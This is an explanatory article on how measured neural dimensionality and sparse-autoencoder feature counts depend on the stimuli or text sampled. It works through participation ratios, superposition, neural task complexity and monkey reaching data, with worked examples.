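# How measured dimensionality and feature counts depend on the stimuli or text sampled

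## What is measured, and on which inputs

Neuroscientists who record from many neurons at once often report the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe how the neurons fire together. Interpretability researchers, who study the inside of artificial neural networks, report a similar number for language models. They count features, which are properties of a text (such as its language, its sentiment, or a mention of dogs) that the model represents internally. Researchers in both fields tend to treat the number as a measure of how complicated the system is.

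Dimensionality and feature counts are both measured on a limited set of inputs. For example, a monkey reaches for eight targets, a mouse looks at some pictures, or a language model processes a few billion words from the web. A low number may mean that the system is simple, or only that the inputs were simple. In *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, Perich (2026) writes that low dimensionality is probably to be expected, given how constrained typical laboratory tasks and stimuli are.

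### Activity as a cloud of points

The firing rates of M recorded neurons at one moment are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A different moment or stimulus gives a different point, so an experiment produces a cloud of points. For an artificial network, the space has one axis per unit, and each token (a word or piece of a word) that the network processes gives one point.

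Neural activity usually has fewer dimensions than the number of neurons recorded, because neurons coordinate. If 100 neurons fired independently, the recording would have 100 dimensions. With coordination it might have 20, an illustrative figure from the Simons Foundation article *The Dimension Question*. In *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) reviewed 20 published experiments on monkeys, rodents and insects. The recordings contained 20 to 993 units, and 12 or fewer dimensions accounted for a large share of the variance.

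Calculating such figures starts with the covariance matrix, which has one row and one column per neuron. Each entry measures how strongly two neurons vary together over the inputs in the experiment, and the diagonal holds each neuron's own variance. Principal component analysis (PCA) then rotates the axes of the space so that the first lies along the direction of greatest variance, the second along the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The variances along these axes are the eigenvalues of the matrix, written λ₁, λ₂ and so on in decreasing order.

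How many axes count? Many researchers stop at a threshold, commonly 80 per cent of the total variance, as Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, note. The participation ratio needs no threshold. It is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_M)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_M²)

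If the eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 1, their sum squared is 6² = 36 and their squares sum to 16 + 1 + 1 = 18, so the ratio is 36/18 = 2. The activity varies along three directions, but so unevenly that they count as two. Spreading the same total evenly (2, 2, 2) gives 36/12 = 3, and putting it all on one axis gives 36/36 = 1. In general, n equal eigenvalues give exactly n when all the others are zero. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015) uses this case to explain the measure. For a wide range of uneven spectra, Gao and colleagues found that the ratio is close to the number of components that explain about 80 per cent of the variance. In the example above, the two largest eigenvalues make up 5/6 of the total, or 83 per cent.

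*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the participation ratio as a "softer" version of the matrix's rank, which is the number of directions with any variance. The ratio never exceeds the rank and can fall far below it, because weak directions add little to it. For example, one eigenvalue of 10 and ten of 0.1 give a participation ratio of 1.2, although the activity varies along eleven directions. The formula does not account for whether the animal depends on the weak directions.

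The result also depends on how many neurons the experimenter records. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, use an exact rewriting of the formula that makes this visible:

PR = N / (1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²))

N is the number of neurons, v is the spread of their variances, m is the average covariance between pairs, and s is the spread of those covariances. All but N are expressed relative to the average variance. For small N, the ratio grows with every added neuron. For large N, it levels off near 1/(m² + s²), so if m² + s² were 0.01, the ratio would not exceed 100 however many neurons with the same statistics were added. In recordings from mouse visual cortex, the extrapolated curve flattened by a few thousand neurons.

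Every entry of the covariance matrix is an average over the stimuli, moments or tokens in the data, so a different set gives different eigenvalues from the same neurons. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* therefore distinguishes the true participation ratio, defined over all possible stimuli and their frequencies, from the value computed from a sample, here called the measured dimensionality. Even without a stimulus, dimensionality can depend on which moments are sampled. The mice in the visual cortex recordings sat at a treadmill in front of a blank gray screen, and their cortical activity still switched among five to eleven distinct states per session, which differed in dimensionality.

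### Straight directions and curved ones

PCA and the participation ratio measure how many straight directions neural activity occupies. If the activity lies on a curve or a curved surface, fewer variables may describe it just as well. Jazayeri and Ostojic call the number of straight directions the activity's embedding dimensionality. Its intrinsic dimensionality is the number of independent variables needed to specify a position within it. They distinguish both from the ambient dimensionality, which is the number of neurons.

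A ring of neural activity shows how participation ratio and intrinsic dimensionality differ. Suppose two neurons respond to an angle θ with activities cos θ and sin θ. If θ is sampled evenly around the circle, the responses trace a flat ring with equal variance along two axes, so the participation ratio is 2. The intrinsic dimensionality is 1, because θ alone determines every point. Adding two neurons with activities cos 2θ and sin 2θ bends the ring into a four-dimensional space, with equal variance along four axes. This raises the participation ratio to 4, but the intrinsic dimensionality is still 1. If the experimenter presents only angles within a 30-degree arc, the same four neurons give a participation ratio of about 1.03, because a short piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight.

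Jazayeri and Ostojic describe work on head-direction cells in mice, neurons that track which way the animal faces. The cells' activity lay on a ring with an intrinsic dimensionality of 1, but the ring was so twisted that its embedding dimensionality was much larger. Perich describes a recording of over 100 grid cells, which help a rat keep track of its position. Their activity occupied about six linear dimensions, and within those it lay on a doughnut-shaped surface with two intrinsic dimensions. All three numbers are correct, so two papers can call the same recording high-dimensional and low-dimensional without contradicting each other. Comparing experiments is therefore only useful if they used the same definition of dimensionality.

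### Features as directions

Interpretability researchers have mostly borrowed the picture of a space with one axis per unit, but they use it to study features. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a network represents each feature as a direction in this space. The activation on a given text is a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. For example, the activation on a French text about dogs includes some of the French direction and some of the dog direction.

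"Feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They leaned towards the last, with reservations. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature broadly as a function from texts to numbers, which exists whether or not any model represents it. By that definition there are infinitely many features, so a count makes sense only for those that a particular model represents.

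The number of features can exceed the number of units. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. When features are represented along these directions, reading one feature also picks up a little of the others, because the directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement "superposition" and the cross-talk "interference".

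Superposition works well when features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently present with probability p. The network adds 1 to a single unit for the first feature and subtracts 1 for the second. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is wrong only when both are present, because they cancel and the unit's value is the same as when neither is present. When p is 1 per cent, this happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the decoder recovers about 99 per cent of the variance of each feature. A linear decoder, which cannot treat positive and negative values differently, recovers at most half.

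Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When every feature was usually present, the networks learned to store only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, they stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, they stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. The networks were all the same size, so the number of features they stored depended on how often the features appeared in the training data.

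The pentagon also shows why a feature count and a participation ratio are not interchangeable. Its five features lie in a plane, so the participation ratio cannot exceed 2 on any set of inputs. PCA cannot find the five features, because it returns only perpendicular directions, and no more of them than there are units.

### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

Researchers therefore look for the directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller piece of machinery that they train on the activations of the network under study. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give a current example. They trained SAEs on three Qwen3 models, a family of language models from Alibaba. Their recipe starts with text: the language model reads it, and the researchers collect its activation vector x at a chosen layer for every token.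 An encoder turns x into a much longer list of numbers, f(x), and a decoder rebuilds x from that list:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here σ is a function that sets low values to zero, and the W's and b's are numbers that training adjusts. Each entry of f(x) is a latent. Each latent has its own column in W_dec, a direction in the model's activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training lowers a loss with two parts:

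loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α · (penalty on active latents)

The training loss of a sparse autoencoder has two parts, the reconstruction error and a penalty that makes the latents sparse. The coefficient α sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. In the classic version, the penalty is the sum of the latents' absolute values. He and colleagues instead penalise the number of nonzero latents, and give each latent a learned threshold below which it stays off. For the smallest model, they aimed for an average of 80 or 160 active latents per token.

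Researchers choose the number of latents in an SAE, the dictionary width, before training begins. For the smallest model, He and colleagues chose widths of about 16,000 and about 65,000. They attached an SAE at three places in each of the model's 28 layers, so the wider dictionaries hold about 5.5 million latents in total. The settings determine this total regardless of what the model contains. A latent need not correspond to any feature of the model, and one feature may be spread over several latents. At one of the three places, the output of the attention layers, the wider dictionary preserved the model's performance less reliably than the narrower one. He and colleagues suggest that the wider dictionary split stable features into finer and less consistent pieces.

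A count also depends on how many latents each input may use. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) distinguishes dictionary size, the total number of features, from description length, the largest number of features that any one input requires. It proves that if the inputs explore every combination of features, a dictionary with even one feature fewer than the original must use twice as many features on some input to still describe every input perfectly. This condition is demanding for real text, where most combinations never occur.

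Curved representations further complicate the count. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model represents the character count as a position on a curved, low-dimensional shape in its activation space. Families of sparse features each cover stretches of that shape, much as place cells in the brain each respond to one part of a room. This one variable therefore takes up several linear dimensions and a family of dictionary entries.

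He and colleagues trained their dictionaries on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and tested reconstruction on a held-out tenth of the same sample. Their scores therefore measure how well the dictionaries reconstruct activations on similar text. If the model can represent a feature but none of those pages activates it (a silent feature), the training data contain no evidence of it.

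### Capacity, repertoire and measurement

Three quantities hide behind the phrase "how many dimensions" or "how many features", and much confusion comes from reading one as another.

Capacity is the number of dimensions or features a system could hold. For linear dimensions, it is the number of neurons or units. For features, it depends on the requirements one sets. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers have discussed as capacity, from the ratio of features to dimensions to the number of functions a network can compute. Garg and colleagues prove bounds for a demanding case, in which one linear map must recover every feature to within a small error. If at most k features are active at once, a number of neurons proportional to k² log m is enough to store m features, and not many fewer would do. For fixed k, the number of storable features therefore grows exponentially with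 the number of neurons. Doubling k, however, requires roughly four times as many neurons, and k depends on the inputs as much as on the network.

A system's repertoire is the number of dimensions or features it uses across all the inputs it could meet. People who ask how complex a brain area or a model is usually want to know its repertoire, but nobody can observe this directly, because nobody can show a mouse everything it might ever see. Experiments measure only how many dimensions or features appear on the inputs in the sample. The neuroscientist Marius Pachitariu told the Simons Foundation that most experiments had used low-dimensional stimuli and had therefore explored only a low-dimensional part of the patterns that neurons can produce. Gao and colleagues formalized this concern as neural task complexity, an upper limit on measured dimensionality that follows from the task and the smoothness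 of the activity. Definitions in interpretability also depend on the inputs. For Garg and colleagues, a linear readout recovers a feature *on a set of texts* if its error stays small for every text in the set, so the definition does not cover how the readout performs on other texts.

Suppose a circuit has 150 neurons, but its wiring confines their activity to 100 equal and independent directions. A suitable input can drive any one direction with a variance of 1 without affecting the others. The circuit's capacity is 150 linear dimensions and its repertoire is 100. Inputs that drive every direction equally give 100 eigenvalues of 1 and a participation ratio of 100²/100 = 100. If an experimenter trains the animal on a task that drives only five directions, the covariance matrix has five nonzero eigenvalues, each equal to 1, and the participation ratio is 5²/5 = 5. More trials of the same task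 or a better electrode array would not change this result, because the task does not drive the other 95 directions.

A second circuit, whose wiring allows only those five directions, gives the same eigenvalues and the same participation ratio of 5. No analysis of the recordings from this task can distinguish the two circuits. That would take inputs that could drive the other 95 directions, and drive them often. If the experimenter broadens the task so that each of the 95 is active on one input in a hundred, while the original five stay active throughout, each rare direction has a variance of 0.01. The eigenvalues then sum to 5.95 and their squares to 5.0095, so the participation ratio is only 7.1 even though all 100 directions are in use.

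## Neural task complexity as an upper bound on dimensionality

In the example of the two circuits, the task drove five directions, and the recording could not show whether the circuit had others. In a real experiment, nobody knows in advance how many directions the task could drive, either. The neural task complexity (NTC) of Gao and colleagues is an upper bound on that number that an experimenter can calculate from the recording.

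Dimensionality was low in all 20 experiments in their survey, which covered smell, touch, vision, memory, decisions and movement. This may be because researchers record too few neurons. A mammalian circuit for a complex behaviour contains between a million and a billion neurons, and the number that researchers can record at once has doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1960s. At that rate, complete recordings are 100 to 200 years away, so it would help to know now whether their dimensionality would be any different.

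Many researchers suspect that the low dimensionality measured in neural activity comes from the task. *Structure and variability of delay activity in premotor cortex* found that when monkeys prepared to reach for a point on a plane, the activity mainly encoded the two coordinates of the endpoint and the maximum speed. These three variables are enough to specify a quick reach, and the paper suggests that the task may explain the low dimensionality. In *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, recurrent networks trained on simple cognitive tasks had activity with an intrinsic dimensionality of two or three. The only key variable they had to encode was the angle of the response, and the remaining dimensionality came from switching that representation on and off. Gao and colleagues turned this suspicion into a quantity, neural task complexity, that experimenters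 can compare with the dimensionality of their data.

### The limit for a single reach

Suppose a monkey reaches for one target. The experimenter repeats the reach many times, aligns the trials to when the hand starts to move, and averages each neuron's firing rate across trials. This gives one population pattern for each moment of the reach. Together the patterns trace a curve through a space with one axis per neuron.

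The curve cannot turn arbitrarily fast, because the population's activity changes gradually. Its correlation time τ is roughly how long one has to wait before the pattern changes appreciably. During each stretch of length τ, the curve can bend into about one new dimension. For a reach of duration T, the maximum is therefore proportional to T/τ:

NTC for one reach = √(2/π) × T/τ ≈ 0.8 × T/τ

The factor of 0.8 comes from a different way of calculating the participation ratio. Instead of the covariance matrix of the neurons, one can use a matrix with one row and one column per moment, in which each entry measures how similar the population's patterns at two moments are. The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, apart from a common factor that cancels in the participation ratio. In terms of the second matrix,

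PR = (sum of the diagonal entries)² / (sum of the squares of all entries)

In a simple example with six moments, each pattern is scaled to have a similarity of 1 with itself, and the subtraction of each neuron's mean is skipped. If all six patterns are unrelated, only the diagonal entries are nonzero, and the ratio is 6²/6 = 6. If they form three unrelated pairs of identical patterns, each pair fills four entries with 1, and the ratio is 6²/12 = 3. The more the moments resemble each other, the larger the denominator and the lower the dimensionality.

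In real data, similarity fades gradually as two moments move apart. In the monkey recordings that Gao and colleagues analysed, it followed a bell curve, exp(−t²/τ²), where t is the interval between the moments. For a recording much longer than τ, this shape gives the factor √(2/π), while an exponential decay, exp(−|t|/τ), gives a factor of 1. This 20 per cent difference is unimportant for explaining why 100 neurons show fewer than ten dimensions.

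### Several task parameters, or separate stimuli

Most tasks vary other parameters as well as time. If the monkey reaches in all directions around a circle, each combination of time and reach angle has its own population pattern. These combinations form a cylinder, with time along its length and angle around it. Activity also changes gradually with angle, so it has a correlation length Δ, which is roughly the average width of the neurons' tuning to direction. The full circle is 2π radians, so at any moment the patterns for all directions can occupy at most about √(2/π) × 2π/Δ dimensions.

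The total is largest if the activity's variation over time and its variation over angle are independent. In that case the two limits multiply:

NTC = (2/π) × (T/τ) × (2π/Δ) = 4T/(τΔ)

For a task with K parameters, the general formula is

NTC = C × (L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K) / (λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ_K)

L, in the numerator, is the range of each task parameter in the experiment. λ, in the denominator, is the correlation length of the neural activity along that parameter. C is a constant that depends on how the similarity between activity patterns falls off as the parameters change. If it falls off as a bell curve, C is (2/π) to the power K/2, where K is the number of parameters. Doubling the duration of a movement or halving the correlation time of the activity doubles the NTC.

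Some experiments use separate stimuli, such as P unrelated pictures, and average the responses to each into one pattern. These stimuli have no range to divide by a correlation length, and the NTC is P because P patterns can occupy at most P dimensions. Subtracting each neuron's mean over the stimuli lowers this maximum to P − 1.

For this case Gao and colleagues also calculated what a completely unstructured response would look like. If every stimulus evokes an independent random pattern and the experimenter records M neurons, the expected participation ratio is

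PR = P / (1 + P/M)

For 100 stimuli, the dimensionality expected from random responses is about 91 with 1,000 neurons but only 50 with 100 neurons, because random patterns overlap by chance when the sample of neurons is small. This expected value is a more useful comparison than the number of stimuli, P. A measured value well below it suggests that the circuit confines its activity to fewer dimensions, while a value above it suggests that the circuit makes its responses to different stimuli more distinct than chance would.

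### Why the activity cannot exceed the NTC

The intuition about a bending curve explains why dimensionality should grow with T/τ, but it does not establish a strict maximum, which Gao and colleagues prove. They start from the matrix of similarities between conditions and remove structure from it step by step. Each step preserves the sum of the diagonal entries, whose square is the numerator of the participation ratio, and never increases the sum of squares in the denominator, so the participation ratio never falls.

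The first step is to replace all similarities between moments a given interval apart with their average, which never increases the sum of their squares. For example, similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 contribute 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, but two similarities of 0.5 contribute only 0.5. The second step, if necessary, is to set similarities between distant moments to zero. An oscillating circuit, for example, returns to the same pattern once per cycle, so moments a full cycle apart are very similar. Without those similarities, the matrix describes a path that never revisits its earlier patterns and can occupy more dimensions.

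When a task has several parameters, such as time and angle, similarity may fade over time differently for nearby angles than for distant ones. Gao and colleagues separate the parameters by replacing this joint pattern with the product of a time profile and an angle profile, chosen so that the sum of squares cannot grow. The participation ratio of such a product is the product of the separate participation ratios, so the limits for time and angle multiply.

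At the end, the only structure left is the range of each parameter and the smoothness of the activity along it. The participation ratio of this simplified dataset is the NTC, by definition. The original data cannot have a higher one, and they cannot have more dimensions than recorded neurons either. With D for the measured dimensionality and M for the number of neurons, the theorem is

D ≤ min(M, NTC)

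### Two monkeys reaching for eight targets

Gao and colleagues applied the theorem to recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys, H and G, as they reached from a central point to eight surrounding targets. They averaged the recordings over roughly 150 trials per direction for monkey H and 220 for monkey G, using data from 250 ms before the hand moved to 350 ms after.

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
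|---|---|---|
| Duration T | 600 ms | 600 ms |
| Correlation time τ | 126 ms | 146 ms |
| Correlation length in angle Δ | 1.82 rad | 1.91 rad |
| NTC = 4T/(τΔ) | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Measured dimensionality D | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| D/NTC | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Recorded neurons M | 109 | 42 |

For monkey H, T/τ is 600/126 = 4.76 and 2π/Δ is 6.28/1.82 = 3.45. Their product is 16.4, and multiplying by 2/π gives a neural task complexity of 10.5. Neighbouring targets are 45 degrees apart, well within the correlation length of 1.82 radians (about 104 degrees), so reaches to them produce similar patterns. Eight targets therefore produce far fewer than eight times the dimensions of one reach.

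The neural task complexity (NTC) is close to the measured dimensionality and far below the number of neurons. According to Gao and colleagues, even recording all of the roughly 500 million neurons in a macaque's motor cortex would not show more than 10.5 dimensions in monkey H or 8.6 in monkey G on this task, as long as the other neurons resembled the ones already recorded.

These ceilings are slightly too low. The simple formula is accurate only when T is much longer than τ, and Gao and colleagues note that it underestimates dimensionality for short recordings. Here T is only four to five times τ. An exact calculation for a bell curve of the same width gives ceilings of about 11.4 for monkey H and 9.5 for monkey G. The comparison with the number of neurons still holds, but the gap between the measured dimensionality and the ceiling is wider.

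If the task sets the limit, removing neurons should hardly change the dimensionality, and shortening the task should reduce it. Gao and colleagues tested both predictions on the existing data. They cut random segments of 100 to 600 ms from reaches in a single direction and compared each segment's dimensionality with its T/τ. They also took single moments of the reach and compared the dimensionality across all directions with 2π/Δ, which varies during the movement as the neurons' tuning widens and narrows. They repeated the analyses after removing a third or two thirds of monkey H's neurons and half of monkey G's. The dimensionality rose with both ratios, close to the predicted line, and changed little when they removed neurons.

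The neuron-dropping result is good evidence that recording more neurons of the same kind would not have raised the measured dimensionality. The shortening test is weaker evidence, because almost any smooth curve has fewer dimensions when it is cut shorter. In the comparison across directions, the task stayed the same. The angles always covered the full circle, and only the smoothness of the activity varied. The data could not show whether a richer task would have raised the dimensionality of the same neurons' activity.

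Gao and colleagues did make a prediction for a richer task, in which a monkey reaches to points all over a sphere around its shoulder. The task has three parameters, time and two angles. Using the averages from the two monkeys, they estimated T/τ as 4.41 and 2π/Δ as 3.37 for each angle:

NTC = (2/π)^(3/2) × 4.41 × 3.37 × 3.37 ≈ 25

They concluded that no recording of motor and premotor cortex during such reaches would show more than about 25 dimensions, however many neurons it included. They noted that the ceiling would be higher if the correlation lengths were shorter. But they also overestimated the ceiling by letting both angles run through a full circle, which covers every direction twice. Directions on a sphere need a full circle for one angle and a half circle for the other, and with those ranges the same formula gives about 13. By this estimate, reaching in three dimensions would raise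 the ceiling only slightly from the 10.5 found for monkey H on the flat task.

A separate theorem in the same paper shows that if the activity is spread widely enough across neurons, the number of neurons needed to recover its geometry grows only with the number of task parameters times the logarithm of the NTC.

### Limited by neurons, by the task or by the circuit

Comparing D with both M and the NTC distinguishes three situations. In a neuron-limited recording, D is close to M and far below the NTC. For example, a recording of 20 neurons might have 18 dimensions in a task with an NTC of 200. The experimenter should then record more neurons, because doing so will probably raise the measured dimensionality.

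In a task-limited recording, D is close to the NTC and far below M. Recording more neurons will not raise the dimensionality of the averaged activity; raising it requires a more complex task. Gao and colleagues classify the recordings from both monkeys as task-limited, and they suspect that many of the experiments in their survey are too.

If D is far below both M and the NTC, the recording is circuit-limited. The number of neurons, the task and the smoothness of the activity would all allow more dimensions to be measured, but the activity has fewer. Gao and colleagues consider this the only case in which low dimensionality reveals a constraint in the circuit beyond smoothness. Most low dimensionalities in the literature are reported without an NTC, so a reader cannot tell which case applies.

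The ratio D/NTC puts this comparison on a scale from 0 to 1. Gao and colleagues liken it to a measure from information theory. A certain fly neuron carries about 90 bits per second about what the fly sees. Its spikes have an entropy of about 180 bits per second, which is the most information they could carry, so the neuron carries about half of the maximum. The rate of 90 bits per second is hard to interpret without that maximum, just as a dimensionality of 7.1 is hard to interpret without knowing that the limit is 10.5.

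There is no agreed ratio of dimensionality to NTC at which a recording stops being task-limited and becomes circuit-limited. Gao and colleagues describe the monkeys' dimensionality as only slightly below the NTC. That is fair as an order-of-magnitude claim, since 7.1 dimensions is much closer to an NTC of 10.5 than to the 109 neurons recorded. But monkey G reaches only 53 per cent of its NTC, or 48 per cent of the more exact ceiling, and smoothness and the range of the task do not explain the shortfall of about half.

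### Activity that reaches the ceiling and activity that does not

Gao and colleagues simulated a circuit whose dimensionality, D, is well below the NTC, to rule out the possibility that the theorem is circular. The NTC uses the correlation lengths of the same activity whose dimensionality it limits, so D might have been close to the NTC whatever the circuit did.

The circuit has 400 neurons and behaves like a chain of 400 activity patterns. At each time step, every pattern keeps 30 per cent of its strength, passes 70 per cent to the next pattern, and receives random input. Activity moves quickly down the chain, so individual neurons change fast and the correlation time is only 7.8 steps. Over 800 steps the NTC is 800/7.8, or about 102. (The similarity decays exponentially here, so the constant is 1.) But the later patterns accumulate input from all the earlier ones, so most of the variance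 lies near the end of the chain. The wiring therefore limits the participation ratio to 40, well below the bound of 102 calculated from the smoothness of the activity.

So the theorem is not circular. The example also shows how hard it is to distinguish a task limit from a circuit limit. Gao and colleagues designed this circuit to be circuit-limited, and its D/NTC is 0.39, compared with 0.53 for monkey G, which they call task-limited.

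At the opposite extreme, random smooth activity reaches the upper bound. Gao and colleagues generated such activity by drawing each neuron's response at random, constraining only how smoothly it varied along two task parameters. Both parameters had a range of 100, and the correlation lengths were 12 and 20, which gives an NTC of (2/π) × (100/12) × (100/20), or about 26. With 1,000 simulated neurons, the participation ratio was also 26. This follows from the proof, whose steps remove every kind of structure except smoothness, because random smooth activity has no other structure.

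If the experimenter records only M neurons, random smooth activity has an expected participation ratio of NTC/(1 + NTC/M), which is below the ceiling set by the NTC. The same formula applies to random responses to separate stimuli, with P in place of the NTC. For monkey G, with 42 neurons and an NTC of 8.6, the expected value is 7.1 and the measured value was 4.6, so the small number of neurons explains only some of the shortfall. For monkey H, the expected value is 9.6 and the measured value was 7.1. Because both measured values are below the expected ones, the activity in both animals has some structure beyond smoothness.

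Gao and colleagues write that motor cortex is about as complex as the task and the smoothness of its activity allow, but "complex" here means only high-dimensional. A ratio near 1 is not a sign of sophisticated computation, because random activity would have the highest possible ratio.

Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, calculated how many dimensions the activity of a network with random connections would occupy over a limited time, and compared the results with Gao and colleagues' monkey data. For segments longer than the correlation time, the random network could have a dimensionality as low as that of the monkey data. For shorter segments, the model did not match the data, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to details of single neurons that the model leaves out.

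The agreement says little about how the brain is wired. At these durations, the model's possible dimensionalities spanned a range of only about 3, whatever the strength of the external input. Their formula makes the reason clear. For recordings that last several correlation times, it amounts to

1/D = 1/D∞ + τ/T

Here D∞ is the dimensionality that the network would show in an unlimited recording under constant input, and τ is defined so that the constant factor is exactly 1. If T/τ is 5, a network with a D∞ of 20 would show 4 dimensions, and a network with a D∞ of 200 would show 4.9. This tenfold difference in D∞ changes the measurement by less than one dimension, so short tasks hide most of the differences between circuits as well as limiting the measured dimensionality.

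The comparison is loose because Zhao and colleagues model fluctuations around a steady response to constant input, while Gao and colleagues averaged over trials, which removes most fluctuations that do not follow the timing of the movement. Still, a random network can produce dimensionalities as low as those measured in the monkeys, so low dimensionality alone is not evidence of specially organised wiring.

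### What the theorem assumes about the neurons and the task

Neural task complexity (NTC) depends on the recorded neurons as well as the task. The duration of a reach and the number of directions describe the task, but τ and Δ are estimated from neural activity. A circuit whose activity changes slowly has a long correlation time and therefore a low NTC, so it can be "task-limited" in a task where a faster circuit would show many more dimensions. The theorem assumes smooth activity without explaining its source. If the circuit's wiring produces that smoothness, then part of the supposed task limit is a property of the circuit.

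For the same reason, one cannot judge a task's NTC by how simple the task looks. In *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) trained two monkeys to press on a fixed handle. The force moved an icon up and down on a screen, and the monkey had to make it follow a scrolling path of dots. The arm did not move, and the monkey controlled only how hard it pushed. Yet explaining 90 per cent of the variance in motor cortex took more than 75 principal components, while studies of reaching often report 10 to 12. Four components were enough for the motor units, the groups of muscle fibres that produced the force.

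This does not contradict the theorem. The monkeys followed 11 or 12 different force profiles, from steady pressure to fast waves, and the NTC would be high if the cortex produced quite different patterns for each. Amematsro and colleagues found that it often did, even when the forces were similar. They think the monkeys used different control strategies, correcting errors as they arose for slow profiles and producing the force from memory for fast ones. The result is evidence against assuming that a task with only one external degree of freedom is simple and therefore explains a low dimensionality.

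Recordings from freely flying bats fit the prediction that richer behaviour produces more dimensions. Styr, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Motor Cortical Computations Underlying Natural Dexterous Movement in Freely Flying Bats*, recorded from the part of motor cortex that controls the wings. For one flight path, they needed 75 principal components to explain 90 per cent of the variance among 203 units. Some of the difference from reaching may come from duration. The flight took about 25 wingbeats of roughly 120 ms each, or about three seconds, which is five times as long as the monkeys' reaches. If the correlation time were the same, the longer duration alone would make the NTC five times as high. A count of components at 90 per cent also includes weak directions that barely affect a participation ratio, so neither this count nor the one from the force task is directly comparable with monkey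 H's 7.1.

The theorem applies to the recorded neurons. Extending the ceiling to the rest of the brain area requires assuming that the unrecorded neurons vary about as smoothly as the recorded ones. Gao and colleagues list several ways this assumption could fail. The electrodes might cover only part of an area in which neurons at different locations have different roles, or the area might contain several cell types that behave differently. If the unrecorded neurons respond faster or have narrower tuning, the correlation lengths shrink and the ceiling rises. Experimenters who record from several brain areas would have to apply the theory to each area separately.

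Dimensionality also does not always level off as early as it did in the monkeys. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* reports that in the sensory cortex of alert rats, dimensionality grew in proportion to the number of neurons, both during stimuli and between trials. In the mice that sat in front of a gray screen, the curve flattened only after a few thousand neurons. Neither case violates the theorem, because activity between trials or in front of a gray screen has no task parameter whose range could set a limit.

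The monkeys' numbers also depend on averaging across trials. Activity on a single trial reflects attention and other internal states that the task does not control, and averaging removes their effects along with the noise. If movement timing varies from trial to trial, averaging also blurs fast changes, which lengthens τ and lowers the NTC. Gao and colleagues also subtracted the activity common to all eight directions before calculating the dimensionality. According to Styr and colleagues, at least half of the variance in reaching tasks is similar across movements. The values of 7.1 and 4.6 therefore describe how the averaged activity differs between directions, which is only part of what motor cortex does during a reach.

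Averaging over trials becomes harder when experimenters make their tasks more complex, as the theory implies they should. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, point out that an animal in a rich task may rarely repeat the same behaviour, which leaves nothing to average. They analysed a simplified case in which the noisy responses of M neurons to P stimuli lie near a flat subspace of K dimensions. Estimating K from single trials requires M and P each to exceed K. The signal-to-noise ratio of a neuron times √(M × P) must also, roughly, exceed K. If K is 20 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.1, √(M × P) must exceed 200, a threshold that 200 neurons and 200 stimuli would only just reach.

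## Telling a simple task from a constrained circuit

When measured dimensionality is close to the neural task complexity, the task and the smoothness of the activity are enough to explain it, but this does not show that the circuit would produce more dimensions in a richer task. Perich thinks that both the task and the circuit contribute, because recurrent connections between neurons also make some activity patterns hard to produce. Recording one task is not enough to separate the two effects, but experimenters can also add conditions, reward the animal for producing unfamiliar activity patterns, or record when there is no task.

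### Adding conditions to a memory task

If the task sets the limit, adding conditions should raise the dimensionality of the same neurons' activity. A memory experiment with two monkeys allows this comparison within a single trial. Each monkey saw one of four objects and, after a delay, one of the remaining three, and had to remember both objects and their order. A second delay followed. In some blocks of trials the monkey then had to recognise the sequence when it appeared again, and in others it had to look at the two objects in the right order. There were 4 × 2 = 8 possible conditions during the first delay (the object and the type of test) and 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 during the second.

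Researchers analysed 237 neurons from the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, an area involved in working memory and planning. They used a measure that *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* calls shattering dimensionality, rather than the participation ratio. There are 2^c ways to divide c conditions into two labelled groups. The researchers estimated how many of these divisions a weighted sum of the firing rates could separate, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number. As they included more neurons, the result levelled off near its maximum, which was 8 in the first delay and 24 in the second. For populations larger than 237, they added artificial neurons made by swapping the object labels in real recordings, after checking that this did not create extra dimensions.

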